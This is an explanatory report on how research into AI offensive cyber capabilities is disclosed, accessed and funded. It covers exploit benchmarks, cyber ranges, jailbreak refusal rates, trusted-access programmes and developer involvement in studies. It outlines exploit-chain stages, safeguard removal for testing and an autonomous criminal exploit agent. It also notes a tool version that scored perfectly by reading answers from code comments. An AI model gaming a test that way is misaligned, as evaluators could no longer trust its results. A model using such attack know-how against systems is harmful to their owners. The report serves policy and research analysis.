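# Disclosing research on offensive AI capabilities: briefings before publication, model credits from developers, and the role of AI companies

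## What offensive AI capability research is and what there is to disclose

Offensive AI capability research studies what AI systems can contribute to attacks on computers, such as finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, or moving from machine to machine inside a network. Universities, AI companies, security firms and government institutes all do this research, mostly to learn how much a new model would help attackers before attackers find out. The results are dual-use because a method for finding flaws helps both people who repair them and people who break in. Researchers therefore have to decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail. Security researchers worked out how to do this for ordinary software flaws long ago, but their approach only partly applies to AI.

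### From a known flaw to a working exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and it may sit in a program for years without hurting anyone. An exploit is the code or input that uses the flaw to do harm, for instance by running commands the attacker has no right to run. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit has remained difficult even for human specialists after decades of research, according to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of exploit writing built on 898 real flaws.

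*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far AI agents (models that work step by step with software tools) could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. The agents were given the repair for each flaw and a short description of it. A flaw of this kind can make V8 mistake one type of data for another, and so read or write memory in the wrong place. After Google publishes a repair, the flaw remains in the browsers of people who have not updated.

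An agent first writes a script that makes V8 run the faulty lines. It then gets the unrepaired version to crash, which proves that the flaw is real but does little damage. Next it turns the crash into a way to read and write memory at addresses it chooses, though only inside a region that V8's designers isolated to contain such flaws. Then it has to escape that region and find where the rest of the program is in memory, which the operating system randomizes to make this hard. Finally it redirects the processor to its own instructions. A web page can now run an attacker's code inside the browser's process, with one more barrier between that process and the rest of the computer.

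In May 2026, nearly all of the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could reach the faulty lines and cause crashes. Among them, only GPT-5.5 reached the last step, and only on one flaw. It did so only when it ran in OpenAI's own harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, reached that step on 18 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the same benchmark by September. OpenAI's staff suspected that the old flaws might have been in the model's training data, so they assembled 20 newer ones. Astra reached code execution far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on those too. During that test it also found and used two zero-days, vulnerabilities not yet known to those who could fix them.

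### Where capability stands in late 2026

Writing an exploit is only one part of an attack. To measure how well models can carry out a whole attack, the UK government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into and take over. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

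The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The range follows many recommended defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

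The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which are a developer's measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. This limits what the result implies about the public version, but the finding about the model itself still holds. Two other caveats in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) matter more. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Models have also been less successful on other tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model solved 86 of 226 challenges drawn from real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

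Criminals already use such systems, if less impressive ones. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published by the Google Threat Intelligence Group on 16 November, describes an exposed server that hosted a program called exploit_agent. The program examined software updates, identified the flaws they repaired, and built attacks on machines whose owners had not yet installed them. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the same server held data stolen from victims. Google did not disclose how many break-ins succeeded, and it noted that some AI-written exploits failed. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. This matters for disclosure because attackers can use a published repair as instructions for an attack.

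### Four kinds of finding

A study of offensive capability can produce four kinds of findings, which differ in who can act on them and whether a fix is possible.

The simplest thing to disclose is a flaw in someone's software. The company or volunteers who maintain the program can repair it, and users can install the repaired version. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated as high-severity. But somebody has to write each fix, and the backlog of flaws to fix is growing. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone, according to a speech quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks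 in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

A study may instead find a way around a model's safeguards, usually called a jailbreak, such as wording that gets a model to write an exploit it would otherwise refuse to write. The developer can respond by retraining the model, adding filters or closing accounts, but these fixes are seldom complete because users can reword a blocked request. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring would still have to catch the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer cannot apply even these partial fixes to copies that other people hold.

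A capability finding, such as the Zero Energy result, is a result about what AI systems can do rather than a flaw in one product. The developer can respond by delaying the model or restricting access to it, and the large companies have rules for when they must. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that its members' rules mostly depend on whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can run a whole attack without human help. Governments can issue warnings, and every organisation with a network can tighten its defences, but the finding remains true whatever any of them do.

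The last thing to disclose is the tool built to show the capability, such as a harness, a set of working exploits, or the AI-driven worm in a study from Toronto. At first only the researchers have it, so they decide whether to release it, and no patch can undo a release they regret. Lee and Brumley open-sourced all of ExploitBench's code so others can check and repeat the work. Its flaws were already public and repaired, so the release revealed less than it might seem. A general-purpose attack harness is riskier to release. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen attackers use AI frameworks designed for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it.

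One experiment can produce several of these. OpenAI's test on the newer V8 flaws produced a capability finding, two unknown flaws in other people's software and a working chain of exploits. OpenAI published the capability finding on 1 September, while still reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers, and withheld the details of the exploits.

### Coordinated disclosure

The usual procedure for software flaws is coordinated disclosure, in which those who can fix the flaw learn of it first, and the public learns of it after an agreed time or once a fix exists.

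1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, with enough detail to reproduce it. If many products share the flaw, or nobody answers, the finder can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the companies concerned.
2. The finder sets a deadline, or the two sides agree on one. Ninety days is the common standard. Anthropic adopted it for flaws that its models discover, with extensions where needed and seven days for critical flaws that attackers are already using, as SC Media reported.
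3. The maintainer confirms the flaw, writes and tests a repair, and sends it out to users.
4. The finder publishes the details once the repair is out, often after a further pause so that people can install it. If the deadline passes without a repair, the finder may publish anyway.

Researchers set a deadline because without one a maintainer could leave the flaw open indefinitely, and users would never learn that they were exposed. They withhold the details at first because attackers could use them immediately, while users could do little with them until a fix existed. Both reasons assume that the recipient can fix the problem and that most of the danger will have passed by some date. Software flaws fit these assumptions well enough for the procedure to work. The procedure is weakest between the release of a fix and its installation, which is when exploit_agent operated.

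Both assumptions fail for a capability finding. Suppose a university group discovers that a certain model can take over company networks. The group can tell the developer, and the developer can tighten its safeguards, but other developers will soon have equally capable models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. Removing the danger would require repairing most of the world's badly kept networks. Nobody is responsible for that job as a whole, and it will not be finished in ninety days, so delaying publication for that long would not allow time for a fix. Withholding the finding also does not keep it secret for long, since an attacker can discover what a model does by trying it.

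Advance notice of a capability finding can give people time to prepare even when it can't lead to a fix, so I think the lack of a fix isn't reason enough for researchers to publish at once.

Coordinated disclosure for capabilities would need a different recipient. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a clearinghouse that collects evidence of dangerous capabilities from whoever finds them and passes the noteworthy reports to defenders, to give them as much time as possible to respond. Reports would still be made privately, but without the expectation of a fix.

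On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber danger. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI could disclose this quickly because it still controlled the model, and it then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. An outside group that finds the same capability in a model already on sale does not have that control.

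### The staged release of GPT-2

AI researchers had borrowed disclosure practices from the security field before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a paper and a version about one-twelfth the size, and held back the rest. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Before the full release, it shared the model with several universities, whose researchers studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

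The steps resembled those for disclosing a software flaw, but nobody was preparing a patch. The nine-month delay gave people time to study the model and get used to it, but it did not give OpenAI control over the capability. In August, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 to train. Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and others objected that it had shut out independent researchers. By November, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was never large, and there is no way to tell which from this episode.

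With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI stopped releasing the parameters and let people use the model only through its own servers. Releases are still staged, but now by giving some groups access before others. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security functions first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

### Who takes part

*ExploitGym* shows how much the researchers and the companies whose models they test now overlap. Its authors come from four academic institutions and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academics designed the benchmark and the method, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. The companies therefore helped test their own products, and they have a commercial interest in the results.

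Universities employ many of the researchers and answer for their conduct, but university ethics boards developed around experiments on people and may never review a study that attacks only computers. Software maintainers range from Google to unpaid volunteers, so a report that one handles routinely can be a crisis for another. Governments have several roles. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models, and the National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations on defending themselves. The Centre also reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and it responded to the December result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Some states also use exploits for espionage, so researchers have reason to ask which agency will receive a report.

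Publication venues come last in the sequence and often have the least influence. A conference or journal can ask how the authors handled disclosure and reject a paper, though many also press authors to share their code so that others can check the results. Lee and Brumley posted *ExploitBench* as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, and authors usually decide on their own whether to publish a preprint.

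## Getting access to models that will carry out offensive tests

Ordinary commercial models will usually refuse to write an exploit, so a researcher can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have written it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's staff collected requests for advanced security work, such as linking several exploits together or bypassing a login, and counted how many each model carried out. With its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

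The 1.5% mostly measured the safeguards, so anyone who sent those requests from an ordinary account would have wrongly concluded that Sol could hardly attack anything. When OpenAI ran ExploitBench with the outer safeguards removed, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. In *ExploitGym*, default filters likewise stopped GPT-5.5's exploit attempts.

Filters outside the model screen each request, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of those that get through. OpenAI's lower tier of special access removes the filters but leaves the trained refusals, and with that access Sol's completion rate rose only to 2.0%. So a researcher who is told that "safeguards are off" needs to know which ones. OpenAI also warns that the filters may send a request to a fallback model. If the test harness doesn't record the switch, the fallback model's answers will be counted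 as those of the model being tested.

### Ordinary accounts

An ordinary account is still the right choice for testing what any paying customer can get a model to do. It needs no permission, and other groups can repeat the test. The risk is that offensive requests break the company's usage policy and the researcher loses the account.

According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, Anthropic gives safety researchers free use of its standard models but does not exempt them from the policy. Its enforcement staff act once an account's prompts reach a set rate of violations. People who study jailbreaks can apply to a separate bug bounty programme. Researchers already working closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption internally, which favours those with contacts at the company.

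### Trusted access programmes

Trusted access means that a company vets users and then gives them a model with fewer safeguards for security work. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now goes by the name Daybreak. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offered these tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults applying for themselves, companies, governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and older general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol; normal safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
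| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Business and enterprise organisations | Fewer refusals on general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, building offensive tools |
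| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |

A study of exploit writing would normally need OpenAI's Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access. Independent researchers can't apply for either, and it isn't clear that a university lab would qualify. OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak Red don't mention universities. Anthropic tells universities to apply as organisations, but the kinds of evidence it lists for Red Team Access are for in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams. A lab applying as an in-house team would have to document its university's security programme, for instance with an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty at least a year old. Published research counts as evidence of the team's skill. Someone with authority over the target systems would have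 to approve each test in advance. The university must also attest to background checks, limits on outbound network traffic and the use of devices it controls, which rules out a doctoral student's own laptop.

Individual applicants for Daybreak Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks a government ID and signals such as device health.

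OpenAI allows approved users to test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic's basic approval covers work on an organisation's own code and infrastructure, independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure. Work for clients needs a second approval. Anthropic forbids some activities at every approval tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. It states no exception for laboratory networks, so a group that wants to study ransomware on an isolated network should ask Anthropic first.

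Anthropic keeps data from participants in its *Cyber Verification Program* to monitor for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. An October version of the program requires human review of automated warnings by default. OpenAI handles data retention separately and does not waive it when it approves access. If a model finds an unpatched flaw during a study, the details may therefore be stored on the AI company's servers before the software's maintainer knows about the flaw.

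Approval often has no effect until an administrator turns on access for particular users or projects. On some OpenAI models, a request that omits the right setting also runs with standard safeguards. A team could therefore easily publish scores from safeguarded runs by mistake. Models also refuse some requests at every access tier, so the team has to count refusals separately from failed attempts.

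Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its public guidance whether approved users may publish their results or must show them to the company first. Anthropic shows applicants the full programme terms in its portal, and OpenAI requires legal attestations. A research group should check these documents for rules on confidentiality and prior review before it plans a study that depends on the access.

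### Agreements for unreleased models

Outsiders can report a dangerous capability in time for the developer to delay a release only if they test the model beforehand. Anthropic reserves non-public models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Its guidance for researchers does not include the terms of these partnerships or the criteria for choosing partners. Anthropic also gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they have since moved into the Specialized tier. OpenAI gave a group of trusted customers early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, then quoted praise from the technology chief of one of them, SpecterOps, in its launch announcement.

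Because such agreements are private, readers of the resulting research can't tell whether the developer could have blocked or edited it. Authors can make this clear by quoting the agreement's clause on publication, or by stating that there was none.

### Open-weight models

Researchers don't need anyone's approval to run offensive tests on an open-weight model. Details of unpublished flaws stay on the lab's own machines, and another group can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model years later because its parameters never change.

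No one can withdraw the model halfway through a study, either. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this happening to users of hosted models in June 2026. The US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. Access returned at the end of the month. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

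The drawback is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was then the strongest open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. On the 32-step company network, it finished one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models, which the institutes ran without their outer safeguards. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so newer ones should by now be nearly as capable as the closed models were in July.

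Hardware is the other obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Smaller models may be enough for some work. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, note that automated penetration testing used to require hosted frontier models, but that recent studies got competitive results from small ones. But researchers who want to know what a closed model can do still have to test that model, not an open-weight one.

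### The dispute over vetting

Many security professionals think vetting hinders the people it is meant to help. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* summarizes a TechCrunch report on these complaints, and InternetUA's Ukrainian-language *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) describes them in more detail. Even verified users found that the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said it is nearly impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

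Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat, said the policy pushes law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open-weight models. Paolo Stagno, technology chief of Crowdfense, said his colleagues already use local systems to find flaws and write exploits. He said they do this to keep the material in-house, since an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Faster vetting would not change that reason. The evidence of a shift to open-weight models consists of accounts like these, with no figures for how many people have switched.

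According to OpenAI's own documentation, its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, which supports the charge that vetting is opaque. The company has also apologised for a technical verification error that led it to remove some individuals' Daybreak Blue access and ask them to reapply. On its user forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant describes passing the identity check but being turned down without a reason, although Anthropic had approved them immediately. Another applicant, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, gave up, got a refund and switched to a different product.

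The complaint that approval is slow is truer of some tiers than others. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, and it acknowledges that Red Team reviews are running late because of demand. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon.

For some users, even two days is too long. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how Claude Code stopped partway through fixing a flaw in their own product. The engineer objects to handing over a passport and waiting for permission when criminals can use models without safeguards. Delays can matter most during an attack. In *When guardrails go wrong*, Andrew Ng recounts that closed models would not help defend against a cyberattack in July, but an open model did. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security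 teams to record how often their models refuse and to plan for working without them.

The companies argue that they can't judge a user's intentions from a request, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls direct access to a model the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer it, and favours products that deliver only a finished patch or alert. Such products suit a hospital's security team but don't help a researcher who needs to control the prompts and see the raw output. OpenAI adds that a model with fewer safeguards might do harm through its own misaligned behaviour, even when the user is honest.

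Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an approved organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Attackers do use hosted models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations in 2025. Anthropic detected the campaign, but could not have done so if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

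### Does restricting the model miss the system?

Vetting is worthwhile only if denying attackers a model also denies them the capability. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that capability is a property of the model, its harness and the test procedure together, so restricting the model controls only one part. They still consider such restrictions necessary, but not sufficient.

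For their main experiment, they wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, along with harmless code that looked suspicious. They then had a 1.2-billion-parameter open-weight model, tiny by current standards, search for the flaws. The full framework, which combined the model with pattern-matching rules, handmade test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the rules and the handmade inputs, the model triggered none of the flaws, though it pointed to the faulty line for two of them.

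The gap is real, but it is weaker evidence about AI than the totals suggest. The rules and handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine finds, and the one find credited to the model duplicated another component's. Conventional software analysis produced nearly all the finds, so the experiment is a good reason not to credit a model with what its harness did, but it does not show that a harness can turn a weak model into a capable attacker.

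The target was also synthetic, and the framework had been tuned to these nine flaws over five versions. The paper acknowledges that the perfect score is little evidence of how the framework would perform on other software. An early version scored 100% by reading the answers from comments in the code. The experiment used only one size of model, so it cannot show how much a stronger model would have added.

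*AgentFlow* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study they cite, provides better support for their thesis. With the same model, success on 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. The same method, using an open-weight model and 192 graphics processors for a week, found ten zero-days in a widely used browser. Lee and Brumley's results also support the thesis, since GPT-5.5 reached code execution only in OpenAI's own harness. But Kimi K3's zero out of 41 suggests that the choice of model also matters a great deal.

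Riegler and colleagues also tested how well automated grading measures safeguards. They sent 225 attempted jailbreaks to each of two older models and had another AI model grade the replies. The grader counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of those replies. For GPT-4o, the reader found such content in 45.8% of all attempts. Only one person read the replies, and only once, but three automated graders using a stricter rubric also ranked GPT-4o as more harmful. Researchers should therefore check what a model produced before reporting that its safeguards failed.

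The paper concedes that restrictions give defenders time, at least against particular exploits for particular products. It suggests that defenders gain less time against the capability as a whole, because a second developer's model completed the same 32-step attack within weeks of Mythos Preview. It also accepts that holding a model back is a reasonable precaution, because a developer can't foresee everything outsiders will get it to do.

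The paper also discusses another argument for restrictions, based on its own result. The framework took months of expert work, and the small model was nearly useless without it, so an unskilled attacker without a frontier model would achieve little. The paper replies that states and organised criminals have the necessary experts, and that anyone can use a framework once somebody publishes it. This reply holds for skilled attackers, but unskilled ones are still a good reason to restrict models until such frameworks are common.

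A researcher choosing between these routes should also run the harness without the model, or with a much weaker one, and publish that score beside the main result. Otherwise, the results of a trusted-access study and an open-weight study may differ mainly because of their tools, and readers will attribute the difference to the models.

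## Accepting model credits and advice from a developer that does not fund the study

A researcher who has permission to run offensive tests still has to pay for them, and the company that gave permission often helps with the cost. It may offer model credits, meaning free or discounted use of its models, or other non-cash support such as staff time and advice. The company then contributes to a study that ranks its own products. Authors usually disclose this in a sentence or two, stating for instance that a developer gave credits but did not fund the work. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both published in May 2026, relied on help from the companies whose models they compared, and their disclosures of that help differ considerably.

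### How far each form of support reaches

| Support | What the company can affect |
|---|---|
| Credits | Which models the researchers can afford to test, and how often |
| Access without safeguards | Whether the tests measure the model or its filters, and whether they can continue |
| Advice on design | The tasks, tools and scoring rules |
| Experiments run by company staff | The data, including prompts, settings and failed runs |
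| Co-authorship | The analysis, the wording and usually the decision to publish |
| Money | Salaries, and what the group can study next |

Money comes last because it can make researchers' jobs depend on the company, but the order isn't strict. A university group that takes an unrestricted grant from a developer and runs every test itself has more control over its data than a group that takes no money but lets the developer's staff run the tests. Credits can also be large. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the use of Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing.

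Advice on design can change a study's results more than credits can. In an earlier project, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic developed Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's attack plan into the commands that carry it out. They tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, including one based on the Equifax data breach. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, no model completed an attack, and the best result was a single file stolen by Claude Sonnet 3.5.

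Those models are long out of date, the networks had no active defences, and the team built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. But the finding depended on a tool that Anthropic had helped to build, which readers know because the collaboration was public. If Anthropic had suggested the same toolkit in a meeting and the acknowledgements had mentioned only its credits, nobody outside the project would have known about its role in the toolkit.

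### What "credits but no funding" tells a reader

A statement that the developer did not fund the study is useful because it means the developer did not pay the authors to do this work, so their salaries probably did not depend on pleasing it. The statement does not cover how much the credits were worth, whether the company could cut them off, whether it removed any safeguards, who ran the models, who saw a draft, or what the authors earn from other work in the same field.

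### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench at Carnegie Mellon. In their preprint, they wrote that Anthropic had provided credits for evaluating its models, but that "they had no involvement in the measurements themselves or interpretation of results". Lee and Brumley also wrote that they alone had conducted all the experiments, and that they had tested Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement with Anthropic.

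Their website gives a different account. In *Real exploitation is a ladder*, Lee and Brumley write that they have no access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic ran all of its own models on its own infrastructure, using the benchmark's code, and sent back the records. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the same arrangement from Anthropic's side. So Anthropic both gave credits and measured four of the nine models, including the one that reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. The website also thanks OpenAI for credits, which the preprint's statement doesn't mention.

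The preprint's disclosure is therefore wrong on the most important point. Lee and Brumley describe the arrangement on the website, and nothing suggests that they meant to hide it, but someone who reads only the preprint will be misled.

The error affects the result less than one might expect because of how ExploitBench scores exploits. It divides the work into 16 capabilities, and a program built into V8's test shell checks each one without a human or AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the program hides a random value at a random address, and the exploit must return that value. To test code execution, the program picks a random name, and the exploit must give that name to the program's main thread, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. Each check runs three times with the memory rearranged, and the exploit must pass every time.

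Lee and Brumley therefore needed only Mythos Preview's exploits, not the model itself, to confirm that the exploits worked. They report that they audited, reproduced and manually verified what Anthropic sent.

Rerunning an exploit can't show how it was produced, though. Anthropic could in principle have made extra attempts and sent the best ones, or given the model additional instructions. The transcripts would make this harder to hide, and there is no sign that it happened. The arrangement did result in five runs per flaw for each Anthropic model and three for each of the others. Lee and Brumley sensibly used only the runs numbered one to three in their main tables, regardless of their scores.

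Because the code is public, other people can repeat the tests on models they have access to. *Independent ExploitBench Results*, a collection unaffiliated with the benchmark, publishes scores and transcripts. When the benchmark came out, nobody outside Anthropic and its chosen partners could repeat the tests on Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra's later score of 100% likewise came from its developer.

Brumley also has a commercial interest separate from the credits. He is chief AI and science officer at Bugcrowd, a security company that builds training environments in which AI models learn to find and exploit flaws. Some of the leading AI companies already use its services. He wrote in his launch post on the company's site, "ExploitBench shows the ladder. Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." The preprint lists Bugcrowd only as an affiliation.

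In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026), Brumley calls ExploitBench "the first independent benchmark" of its kind, and Bugcrowd's chief executive, Dave Gerry, says the benchmark and the training environments are complementary. The benchmark is good publicity for Bugcrowd because most models complete only part of it and the company offers to help them improve.

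This is a reason to rely on the data over the publicity, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. Brumley's post for Bugcrowd claims that GPT-5.5 got past V8's isolated memory region on about half of the flaws. The results table on the benchmark's website shows it did so on ten of 41, even with all the ways of running the model combined.

### ExploitGym

ExploitGym is larger, and company staff were more closely involved in it. Its 898 tasks use real flaws that maintainers had already fixed: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each task, Wang and colleagues gave the agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent had one attempt of up to two hours to run code with privileges it should not have. To prove it had succeeded, it had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. An AI judge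 then read the record of the attempt to check that the agent had exploited the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. When the team repeated the successful tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

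Seven of the sixteen authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The academics designed the tests, but Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview trials differed from the others in several ways.

Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions that no other model had. Wang and colleagues disclose this in the ExploitGym paper and acknowledge that instructions tailored to a model may improve its score. In a post for Anthropic, Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts. This is probably a slip, because Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both the post and the paper. Measuring how much the file helped would require running Mythos Preview without it.

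The judging also differed, and we can estimate the effect. For most models, two AI judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6, read each successful record, and people settled their disagreements. Only the Claude judge read the successful records from the trials that Anthropic ran. This matters because the comparison between the two leading models depends heavily on judging. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 226 to 210 if every captured flag counts, whichever flaw the agent used, and by 157 to 120 if only the intended flaws count.

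Two of the authors checked the judges against their own reading of 58 records. The GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes. The Claude judge's only mistakes were accepting two of the 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw, an error rate of about 7%. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes. Even an error rate of 23%, near the highest rate consistent with so small a sample, would leave Mythos Preview with about 136 successes, still more than GPT-5.5. The missing judge is therefore a smaller problem than the extra instructions.

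The paper gives no cost figures for Mythos Preview, so readers can't compare what each success cost. Citing the expense, the team ran a longer test of six hours per task on only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, even though GPT-5.5 had run out of time more often than Mythos Preview (on 36% of its tasks, compared with 24%). *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from Berkeley RDI, the centre behind the benchmark, reports that the extra time raised Mythos Preview's successes from 127 to 204.

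The figure of 127 doesn't match the 157 in the main results, possibly because the longer test was a separate run in which the same model did worse over its first two hours. If so, chance alone can move a score by 30 tasks, and a lead of 37 from a single attempt per task is less reliable than it looks.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview for both ExploitGym and ExploitBench. ExploitGym looks less independent because company employees co-wrote it, but its paper is much clearer about who ran the model. ExploitBench's advantage is its scoring, which requires less trust from outsiders.

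### What the tests cost, and what money could not buy

Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 used an average of $34.55 of model time per task. At that rate, attempting each of the benchmark's 898 tasks once would cost about $31,000. The same calculation gives about $23,000 for GPT-5.4, $20,000 for Opus 4.6 and $90,000 for all six models with published costs. These figures exclude Mythos Preview, the repeated tests with defences on, the AI judges, the rented machines and any false starts.

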